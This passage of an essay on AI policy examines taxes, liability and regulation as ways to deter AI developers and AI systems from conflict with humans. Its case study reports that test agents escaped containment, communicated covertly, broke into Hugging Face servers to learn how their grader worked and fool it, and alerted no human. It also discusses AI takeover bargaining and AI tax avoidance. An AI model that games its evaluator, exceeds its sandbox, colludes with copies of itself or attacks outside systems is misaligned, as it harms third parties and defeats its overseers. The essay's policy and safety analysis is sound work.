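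Punishment does not change this result, since a system that already expects people to shut it down has nothing more to lose. A fine for unpaid tax would fail for the same reason. People also cannot rely on granting AI systems a right not to be switched off. Such a right burdens people and gives them little in return, so AI systems would expect people to violate it when the burden became large.

A contract to keep the peace would not work either, because the winner of a war could abolish the courts. But courts can enforce small contracts. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for time on someone's computers. If every trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. An attack would end the trading, so each side has a reason to keep the peace even if it does not trust the other's promises.

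Trade could also prevent war in the two-period example. Suppose a war tomorrow would cost the AI systems another 30 in lost trade. Fighting would then be worth 50 to them instead of 80, so people could keep up to 50 tomorrow. If people also had 80 today, they would have no reason to strike first.

Some evidence from human conflicts supports the idea that trade makes conflict less likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. However, Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914, and none of these cases involved an opponent that could rapidly become much stronger.

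Even in the game, trade makes peace possible but not certain. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of 0. Salib and Goldstein reply that law can help by giving both sides a shared expectation of how the other will behave. That expectation would take time to establish, and a single broken contract or surprise tax might undo it.

### How a tax can use up the gains from trade

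Salib and Goldstein see rights as the first step towards giving AI systems legal duties. A system with savings and contracts has something to lose, so a court can deter it from fraud or violence by threatening a fine. Paying tax could be one of these duties. The threat of a fine would help enforce the tax, but a tax that took nearly everything would weaken this threat by leaving the system with little to lose.

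A tax also makes trade less valuable to the AI system. Salib and Goldstein's simple model leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones. With a small discount, more trades would be needed before peace was worth more than war. Salib and Goldstein say this would generally be the effect of discounting, but if the discount is too large, no number of trades is enough. For example, if each trade counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, perhaps because trading might end, all future trades together are worth only 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from an attack.

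With a discount of 0.05 per cent, all future trades are together worth 6,000 and peace is the better choice. The table shows the effect of a government tax on the AI system's side of each trade.

| Tax rate | What the AI system keeps from each trade | Value of all future trades | Better than an attack worth 5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6,000 | Yes |
| 10% | 2.7 | 5,400 | Yes |
| 20% | 2.4 | 4,800 | No |
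| 50% | 1.5 | 3,000 | No |

Any rate above about 17 per cent makes an attack more attractive to the AI system than trade. The revenue makes peace more valuable to people, but that does not help if the AI system expects to gain more by attacking. The government could restore AI systems' reason to trade by returning some of the money to them, for instance as computing power, but this would not recover the trades that the tax had prevented. In this game each side has a payoff of 1 even without trading, so at a rate above 67 per cent the AI system would stop trading and both sides would lose the gains from trade.

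A property right means little if the government can take the property whenever it likes. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which pursued wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because they could not collect debts from a merchant in prison. AI systems might react similarly if they expected a future government to raise their tax to 100 per cent. A country could try to reassure them by putting a maximum rate in its constitution. But people can amend constitutions, so promises made by humans can be hard to enforce too.

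### A tax on an economy that AI owns

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood work out how high the tax should be if the AI system never fights. They consider an extreme case in which AI systems own most of the economy and use its output for their own purposes, so the paper's consumption tax no longer works.

Korinek and Lockwood model an AI system that owns all the capital, while people live entirely on the tax it pays. Each year the system spends part of its output on its own goals, and the government cannot tax that part. The system pays tax on the rest and reinvests what remains. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's choice of how much to tax with harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow for later.

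They find that the best tax rate is 1 − β, where β measures how much people value consumption next year compared with this year. A common estimate of β is 0.96, which gives a rate of 4 per cent. The rate rises to about 11 per cent if people are less willing to put off consumption and the capital grows quickly.

Suppose the AI system starts with capital of 100. A year's production raises this to 125, and the system spends 5 on its own goals, so 120 remains to be taxed. The table compares taxes of 4 and 20 per cent, assuming growth continues at this pace.

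| | 4% tax | 20% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the first year | 4.8 | 24 |
| Revenue ten years later | 20 | 16 |
| Revenue 25 years later | 165 | 9 |
| AI's capital 25 years later | 3,440 | 36 |

The lower tax raises more revenue from the tenth year on because it leaves the AI system more to reinvest. But after 25 years, the system is almost a hundred times as rich as it would be under the higher tax. If wealth buys military strength, the lower tax also shifts more power from people to the system. By then people would own nothing and would depend on taxes that the system might be able to refuse to pay.

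Korinek and Lockwood study revenue and leave existential risk aside. The AI system in their model spends the same share of its output on its own goals at any tax rate and never resists. They also recommend taxing rents, or profits beyond what is needed to make an investment worthwhile, at rates that could approach 100 per cent, because such a tax does not discourage investment. In the bargaining model, a tax on rents could still lead to war, because an AI system deciding whether to fight would compare its whole share with what it could win, and the tax reduces that share as much as any other tax of the same size.

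### Avoiding tax without a war

An AI system that wanted to pay less tax would have easier options than war, such as tax avoidance. Bogenschneider (2020), in *Will Robots Agree to Pay Taxes?*, expects advanced AI to become good at it. Multinationals already move profits to low-tax countries by setting the prices their subsidiaries charge one another, and an AI system could search through far more such arrangements than a team of accountants could.

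Tax scholars have wondered why multinationals pay as much tax as they do. The usual answer is social norms, meaning a shared sense of how much avoidance is acceptable. Bogenschneider points out that AI systems might learn these norms from their makers or from the internet, or might have none and reduce their taxes to zero. Governments may therefore need the tacit agreement of AI systems to tax them, as they already do with people.

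He thinks AI systems might work out that if they all avoided tax, the resulting fiscal crisis would hurt them too. He also expects them to choose high income taxes, because a high rate makes the deduction for new investment more valuable and because countries with high taxes have often grown quickly.

The point about deductions is weak because a higher tax rate makes the deduction worth more but also takes more of what the investment earns. If a system spends 100 on computers, deducts the full cost and earns 110 from them, a tax rate of 50 per cent reduces its net cost to 50 and leaves it with 55 of the earnings. A rate of 20 per cent reduces its net cost to 80 and leaves it with 88. The return is 10 per cent in both cases, so the system has no reason to prefer the higher rate. The growth of high-tax countries is not conclusive evidence either, since rich countries may be better able to afford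 higher taxes.

Tax avoidance could help prevent conflict. If a tax would leave AI systems with 15 and they need 20 to prefer peace, hiding some income might bring them back to 25. But hidden wealth makes it harder for people to judge how strong the systems are, which makes an information failure more likely. A lower tax that AI systems paid would therefore be safer than a high one they avoided.

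### Would property give AI the means to win?

An AI system with property could buy computing power, hire people and pay for weapons research. Salib and Goldstein argue that this danger is smaller than it looks, because a system that benefits from trade has less reason to attack. Where rights affect the risk at all, they argue, rights should be expected to reduce it. Rights would also make it possible to punish a system for building up dangerous power.

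This reply is good if AI systems stay about as strong as they are when people grant them the rights. It is much less convincing if they use their earnings to grow stronger, because the gains from trade then have to outweigh a growing chance of winning a conflict with humans. A court would also struggle to fine a system that had become stronger than the police.

A tax that limits the growth of AI systems could help. In the two-period example, suppose a tax on the computing power that AI systems own kept their chance of winning a war tomorrow at 50 per cent. People would need 70 today, which leaves up to 30 for the AI systems. The systems could count on 40 tomorrow and would expect 50 from war, so they would accept anything above 10 today. Both sides would prefer this tax to war as long as it left the AI systems between 10 and 30 today.

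The tax would then be useful for slowing the shift in power, and the revenue would hardly matter. It would be close to a cap on AI capability, and inspectors would have to find all of the computing power for it to work. If AI systems hid enough to raise their chance of winning to 90 per cent after all, people would have given up their best opportunity to fight in return for a tax that did not work.

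Tax competition makes this harder. Both models treat people as a single side, but AI systems would deal with many governments and could keep their computers wherever the tax was lowest. A government might also welcome strong AI systems as allies against a rival. A bargain that kept the peace between AI systems and one country would not bind other countries.

### When one side is far stronger

A side that can win a war and lose almost nothing has no reason to bargain. Goldstein compares this to people stepping on anthills, and his paper leaves out AI systems that are vastly stronger than humans. In the example, if the AI systems had a 100 per cent chance of winning and would lose nothing by fighting, they could take the full 100, and they would get nothing in return for any tax they paid.

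Salib and Goldstein also limit their argument to systems of moderate power, but they think this middle range is wide. They expect AI systems to have a reason to trade with people even after becoming better at every kind of work, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of computing produces either 100 designs or 10 repairs, while an hour of a person's work produces one design or five repairs. The AI system is better at both, but each repair it does takes computing time that could have produced 10 designs, so it gains by giving a person one design in exchange for a repair. The person gains too, because in the time a repair takes, they could have produced only a fifth of a design.

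Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trade, but not that the stronger side gains more by trading than by taking what the other has. People need land, food and energy. If an AI system could use the same land and energy to run computers that did more than five repairs an hour, it might gain more by seizing the land and energy than by hiring the person. Salib and Goldstein accept that if human work loses its value to AI, the rights they propose will no longer keep people safe.

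They also say that it might be wise to forbid creating such systems until developers can make them safe, if a ban were feasible. They doubt that one is, for political, practical and geostrategic reasons, so they ask what the law could do if these systems arrive anyway. Their answer could be valuable during the period when AI systems are strong enough to resist people but not strong enough to ignore them. Nobody knows how long that period would last, and it might end sooner the more freely AI systems can reinvest their earnings.

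## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The published accounts are detailed enough for us to consider what a tax, a lawsuit or an inspector might have changed.

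### From a test to a break-in

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it on machines that were not supposed to reach the internet, and switched off some safeguards to see the most its models could do. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

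Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events from the transcripts of about 1,300 agents. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The next day some of them found a way to leave messages for one another in software they shared, and some got onto the internet. About 1,200 agents used this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Between 11 and 13 July about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, using flaws in its systems and login details they had found online. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied private software.

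Hugging Face detected the intrusion, locked the agents out on 13 July and announced on 16 July that someone had breached its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to check whether its data was affected. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and a day later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login details. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

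### Why the agents did it

When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role, it said the models had been looking for the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the attack, concluded instead that it seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked, so that the agents could fool it. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents stuck on them had already worked out how to produce the code that proves success. But they expected the grader to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating.

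The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It judged that about 60 were mainly trying to understand the grader and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' work. The investigators did not check this classification closely, and they warn that the two motives are hard to separate.

OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained the code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. The break-in therefore did not raise their scores.

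The agents behaved much like Russell's coffee robot. They broke into other people's computers because access was useful for passing a test. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This makes Goldstein's idea that copies of one model might act together as a side in a conflict more plausible.

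### What OpenAI did afterwards

On 20 July OpenAI stopped the test and cut off its research machines' internet access. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also delayed its large reinforcement learning runs and put much more computing power into monitoring the agents' written reasoning. On 18 August it said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The break-in was part of the reason, but OpenAI was also worried about the abilities of its next model, Astra.

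On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the internet controls and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead links this pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. Later in September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

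These measures delayed OpenAI's work and probably reduced its revenue, so a company will sometimes slow down even without a tax. But OpenAI decided when to pause and could also decide when to resume.

### What the taxes would have changed

None of the proposed taxes was in force, so any account of their effect rests on reasoning rather than evidence. The decision to examine is OpenAI's choice to resume its tests on 7 July. Two days earlier, its staff had found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared software. They fixed the flaws they knew about before the tests resumed.

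A robot tax would not have affected this decision. The agents were taking a test, so they replaced no workers. If the tax had also covered computers, OpenAI would have paid a few per cent more for them, however well it isolated them.

A token tax on sales would not have applied to the test either, because OpenAI sold nothing. A tax that covered internal use would have applied, but nobody outside OpenAI can estimate the bill. The company removed the exact number of agents and their budgets from the investigators' report, which says only that there were tens of thousands of agents and that the transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. A tax office would also have had to assign a price to tokens that nobody bought.

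OpenAI found that the longer it let agents reason, the more likely they were to join the message board. A tax that made tokens much more expensive might have helped by leading OpenAI to give the agents smaller budgets. But a tax of 2 per cent would hardly have mattered in a test designed to find out what the models could do with very large budgets.

A token tax would also make safety work more expensive. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of tokens to analyse the transcripts, so a 2 per cent tax would have added $8,000. If a company has a second model read everything its agents write, it may pay tax on the same text twice. A rate high enough to shrink the agents' budgets would therefore also discourage monitoring, unless the law exempted it.

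A tax on training would have covered the research model even though it was not for sale. The model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a very steep tax might have led OpenAI not to train it. Only this tax could plausibly have prevented most of the attack, but the rate would have had to be far higher than any proposed in Congress. OpenAI would probably still have trained GPT-5.6 Sol, because it could earn the money back from customers.

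At a lower tax rate, OpenAI would have trained both models and reported their size. OpenAI later discovered that the research model increasingly probed its surroundings during training because it sometimes scored higher for doing so, but the tax return would not have shown this.

### Suing after the break-in

Some liability already applied, since a victim could sue OpenAI for negligence and California had barred defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. OpenAI resumed the tests anyway. This is only weak evidence against liability as a deterrent, because strict liability or large punitive damages might have made the company more cautious.

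The break-in closely resembles the near misses for which Weil would award punitive damages. The damage was limited, the company could pay, and better isolation would also help against a more dangerous system. In the earlier example, $90 billion of expected harm would go unpaid. If a smaller incident is almost certain and the same precautions prevent both it and the larger harm, Weil's formula gives punitive damages of $90 billion. If there were 80 such incidents and courts punished all of them, damages of about $1.1 billion per incident would be enough. But when an incident stays inside the developer's own network, there is no outside victim to sue.

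Proving who caused the break-in was fairly easy because both companies had records of the same login details and outside account. Between 13 and 20 July, though, Hugging Face did not know whom to sue. A developer with poor records might never have learned it was responsible, and a dishonest one might have kept quiet.

Lawsuits have followed, including one that a public interest law group filed against OpenAI on 29 September (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit is without merit. Such an order would work more like a regulation than a price, since OpenAI could not lawfully pay a fee and let the hacking continue.

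On 16 November California's attorney general also sued OpenAI. The complaint calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" and alleges at least 80 other cyber incidents involving OpenAI's agents (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and breaking California's Unfair Competition Law (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*). SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that OpenAI allegedly admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but made only 27 cases public.

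### An inspector before 7 July

OpenAI had several chances to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that the company missed or did not act on. The table lists the clearest signs from OpenAI's own account.

| Date | Warning | Response | Time before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of the later security response do not realise its importance | About six weeks |
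| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the internal network | Staff on call advise that the test need not stop | 14 days |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of shared software | OpenAI fixes known flaws and resumes testing on 7 July | 6 days |

An auditor who visited once a year would probably have missed all of this. One who worked inside the company and saw every security alert might have connected the messages in May with the alert in June. That auditor would also have needed the power to delay the tests, because OpenAI could otherwise have read a critical report and resumed them anyway.

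Even a good inspector might have approved the restart. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, and the agents escaped through one that nobody knew about. On 7 July, an inspector would have done better to ask whether agents that had already cooperated and escaped would try again. The inspector could have insisted on a small, closely monitored trial before OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents.

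The outside review in August was much weaker than this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for it after the event. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their editing.

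The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. An inspector who had to read this much material would face the same problem. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the right to run the models involved. It has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by major developers' agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

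### The case for making it expensive

Money could still have influenced OpenAI before the next test, because a company can pay for better containment, including better isolated machines, more monitoring and staff who can stop a test at night. Some effective safeguards already existed. In experiments after the break-in, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. A separate model that reviews agents' actions would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

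Suppose another safety check before the restart would have cost $80 million in delay and reduced the chance of a break-in by 10 percentage points. If a break-in costs the company $400 million in repairs and paused training, the check saves only $40 million on average, so the company skips it. If fines, damages and lost customers raise that loss to $1.4 billion, the check saves $140 million on average, so the company runs it. These figures are invented, but a penalty of this size is realistic. A court approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement on 20 July 2026 (Sher Tremonte, *A $1.5 Billion Warning*, 2026).

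This argument holds if the company believes that another break-in would be expensive, even if no one calculates the probability of human extinction. Insurers and customers could also demand proof of better containment before signing a contract.

People can only act on warnings they understand, and the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know how the agents had been communicating. A large penalty would give the company a reason to improve its internal reporting, but also a reason to keep incidents secret. Penalties would therefore work better if the law also required developers to report incidents and punished concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

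### What one contained incident cannot show

The test was unusual in combining impossible tasks with very large budgets and reduced safeguards, so the number of agents that joined the attack is weak evidence of how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. OpenAI calls it an outlier, although the incidents California alleges suggest that smaller failures were common.

The incident is also poor evidence that people can contain agents. Most agents on the message board stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, before Hugging Face locked out the rest. The investigators do not know why, but suspect that some outside process shut them down. Other agents continued inside OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster by 19 July.

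More capable agents might not repeat the mistakes made in the July break-in. The July agents misunderstood the grader, got in one another's way and left a huge written record. They tried to deceive automated checks, but investigators found little sign that the agents tried to hide from people. An agent that understood its situation better might have passed the test without attacking anyone, or attacked without leaving a trace. One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, calls the break-in a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If later models cause no visible incidents, either containment has improved or the agents have become better at avoiding detection, and a fine that depends on detection would be zero in both cases.

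## Laws that let governments inspect and stop AI systems

A law can require a developer to hand over information before release and to test its system, and it can ban the system. A fine, by contrast, depends on someone detecting the harm, and a tax works only if it is high enough to change the developer's decision. The company in the earlier example expected to clear $51 billion from a training run, so it would have paid any smaller tax and gone ahead, but a regulator with the power to refuse could have stopped the run whatever the expected profit.

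Officials also need less information to use these laws than to set a corrective tax. They can ask for test results without knowing the probability of catastrophe, although they still have to decide which results are bad enough to stop a release. But a ban whose only penalty is a small fine works like a small tax, so much depends on what officials can do to a company that disobeys.

### What the EU can demand from a developer

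The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches this threshold or the developer learns that it will. Because developers plan their computing power in advance, the notice can arrive before training ends. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also apply the rules to models below the threshold that it decides pose a systemic risk.

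The developer must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. If necessary, it can ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales or withdraw the model from the EU, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

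A developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so a withdrawal may come too late. Withdrawing a model cannot recover copies that people have already downloaded or stop a system running on stolen computers. The rules apply to models that companies put on the EU market, and generally do not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. The model behind most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was probably one of these research models.

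### A $2.1 billion fine and the cost of delay

The maximum fine for these developers is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $70 billion could be fined up to $2.1 billion.

Suppose this company has a new model that would add a fifth to its sales, or $14 billion a year, and that half of this would be profit. Each week of extra testing would then cost it about $135 million in lost profit. The table shows how long a delay would have to last to cost as much as the fine, depending on how likely the company thinks the maximum fine is.

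| Chance of the maximum fine | Expected fine | Delay that costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.1 billion | 16 weeks |
| 50% | $1.05 billion | 8 weeks |
| 10% | $210 million | 11 days |

A company that expected the Commission to catch it would therefore have good reason to spend two or three months on tests. The fine is a much weaker incentive in a race. If the company were competing for the $200 billion prize in the earlier example, a delay that cut its chance of winning by just over one percentage point would cost as much as the largest possible fine.

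If a fifth of the company's sales were in the EU and all of them depended on the model, losing the European market would cost it $14 billion a year in sales, almost seven times the fine. However, a company that expected to win the race might accept that loss and carry on elsewhere.

### Illinois, New York and California

Congress has not passed a comparable law, so some American states have written their own. Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315. Its governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

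The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds, as does California's SB 53, in force since January 2026.

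California's governor signed a second law, SB 813, on 9 September 2026. It creates a system for approving organisations that audit AI, but does not require developers to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

| | Illinois | New York | California, SB 53 | California, SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | The same | The same | Auditors that seek state approval |
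| Independent audit | Every year | Not required | Not required | Voluntary |
| Main dates | Filing from 2027, safety plans and audits from 2028 | In effect from 1 January 2027 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation | None for developers |

Laws in Illinois, New York and California (SB 53) require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. In Illinois and New York, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Both laws include incidents in which a model evades its developer's control, so the lawmakers had strategic conflict in mind as well as misuse by people.

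Both states' laws also cover models that a company never sells. Every three months, large developers must send officials a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, unless the developer and officials agree on a different schedule.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. If nobody is hurt, the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls, and must have done so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could argue that an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, did not qualify. Developers, who are best placed to notice such warning signs, would then have no duty to report them.

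### What the Illinois auditor checks

From 2028, an outside auditor must check each year whether a large developer in Illinois has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own safety plan. The auditor reports on the company's compliance and internal controls but does not have to certify that a model is safe. A company that promised little in its plan could pass more easily than one that promised a lot and fell slightly short.

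The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may forbid it to copy them or take notes. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. But the company chooses its auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

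Illinois requires large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously, update those staff monthly on the investigation, and give directors a quarterly summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This could help because employees may notice a danger months before the yearly audit.

The fines are tiny for a large company. One with $70 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Victims cannot sue under the Illinois or New York law, because only the state's attorney general can enforce these penalties. The Illinois law also doesn't give officials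 a power similar to the Commission's to have a dangerous model withdrawn.

Illinois and New York require every frontier developer to report critical incidents, but they fine only large developers for failing to do so. A new laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it earned $500 million a year, and these laws would not fine it for failing to report a disaster.

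### Could Washington override the states?

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot itself repeal state laws, which remain valid unless Congress or a court overrides them.

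A federal law could also improve on the state ones. DLA Piper (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft by two members of Congress. It would require the largest developers to hire auditors licensed and supervised by the federal government. This would close the gap between states that require audits and states that do not.

Illinois lawmakers prepared for this possibility by letting developers follow a federal law instead of the state one if the federal rules on incident reporting and independent audits are at least about as strict. A federal law that blocked state rules without replacing them would be much worse for safety, since the United States would then depend on what developers chose to disclose or what the EU made them do.

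### Permission before training

Under a licensing system, a developer needs a regulator's permission before it trains or releases a model. The draft federal law would license auditors but would not require developers to get such permission.

From 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois or New York. This requirement is weaker than a licence because officials can ask for more information, but neither law gives them grounds for refusing a complete statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not what the model can do. In Illinois, a company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is much less than the cost of a single large training run.

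A licence could work in three stages. To get permission to train a model, the developer would state how much computing power it planned to use, how it would secure the model and who could stop the training. It would need a second permission before it let the model act on its own inside the company, for example by running experiments or writing software, and a third before it released the model to customers. At each stage, the regulator could refuse, set conditions or allow a small trial first.

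Licensing differs from the laws in force mainly in making developers wait when a system's safety is uncertain. They must first show that the system is safe enough, whereas the EU's rules let them go ahead until the Commission finds a reason to intervene. Licensing suits dangers that can't be reversed, but it also lets a slow or overcautious regulator hold back useful systems.

To help prevent loss of control over AI, a licensing law has to cover a developer's internal use of a system, because the system could escape before it is sold. The law also needs stronger enforcement than a daily fine. For instance, a court could order a company to stop, and a cloud provider could refuse to run large training jobs for unlicensed customers.

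### Unreliable tests

Auditors and regulators are limited by their methods, and Faivre and Cen note that the technology for auditing and evaluating AI is still immature. A poor test can still be worth using, but it may block many safe models. Suppose developers apply to release 100 models, two of which are dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but also wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe ones. On average, the regulator stops 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so most of the refusals are mistakes.

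The test may still be worthwhile. If each dangerous model would do $100 billion of damage and each safe model is worth $2 billion to society, the test prevents $180 billion of harm at a cost of about $20 billion. But a misaligned model might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. If the test then caught only 10 per cent of dangerous models, it would prevent $20 billion of harm, roughly equal to its cost. A false pass could also make people trust a model more than they should.

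Inspectors can reduce this problem by examining the developer as well as the model. Even without a reliable measure of the model's goals, they can check whether a test machine can reach the internet, whether staff read the security alerts and who has authority to stop a run at night.

### Thresholds that age

A computing threshold, like a tax on training runs, becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched next year by one that takes 0.8 × 10²⁶, which the state laws would not cover.

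In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, the tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2025) similarly objects to the EU's sorting of AI into classes of risk. He doubts that lawmakers can classify a technology that keeps changing, and he would prefer a tax based on indices of harm, which might count how often a model invents facts or how much copyrighted material it was trained on. Officials could revise the indices as new problems appeared, and each country would tax the AI used there.

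Avi-Yonah would treat an AI program as a legal person so that governments could tax it separately from its owner's other business. He expects every developer to put each program in a separate company, because the owner would otherwise be fully liable for any harm.

His tax could work well against invented facts, because models make many such errors and officials can count them. But it would be a poor defence against catastrophe, because the index might show nothing until the disaster happened. A separate company would also be less able to pay for a disaster, because it might own little besides the program.

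The EU's rules for general-purpose models are also more flexible than this objection suggests. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament, and it can add a smaller model because of its abilities or its number of users. Illinois is less flexible because its legislature has to pass the changes that officials will recommend in a yearly report from 2029.

### Scarce experts and industry influence

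Few people know how to test the most capable models, and AI companies can pay them more than governments do. California's SB 813 addresses this by requiring the state to set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups give officials access to knowledge they lack, but they also give the industry a chance to shape the rules it must follow.

The 2025 version of SB 813 shows how an audit can end up protecting the companies it examines. It would have made a developer immune from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a model that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A company that could save $1 billion in damages by getting a certificate would have a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Lawmakers dropped the immunity. Under the final law,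 a court can consider an audit as evidence, but passing one does not decide the case.

The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law and that only five senators voted against it. This could mean that the law requires little of the companies, but a careful company can also benefit from audits because its competitors have to pay for them too. The law's small fines are better evidence that it is weak than the companies' support is.

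Industry would influence a tax too. Faivre and Cen expect AI companies to use their money and expertise to obtain exemptions and narrow tax bases, while the workers and consumers who would benefit from the tax are harder to organise. A regulator can limit this influence by choosing the auditors, rotating them and making them publish their methods. Paying its own experts well would also help, but that requires funding.

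### Making developers pay for inspectors

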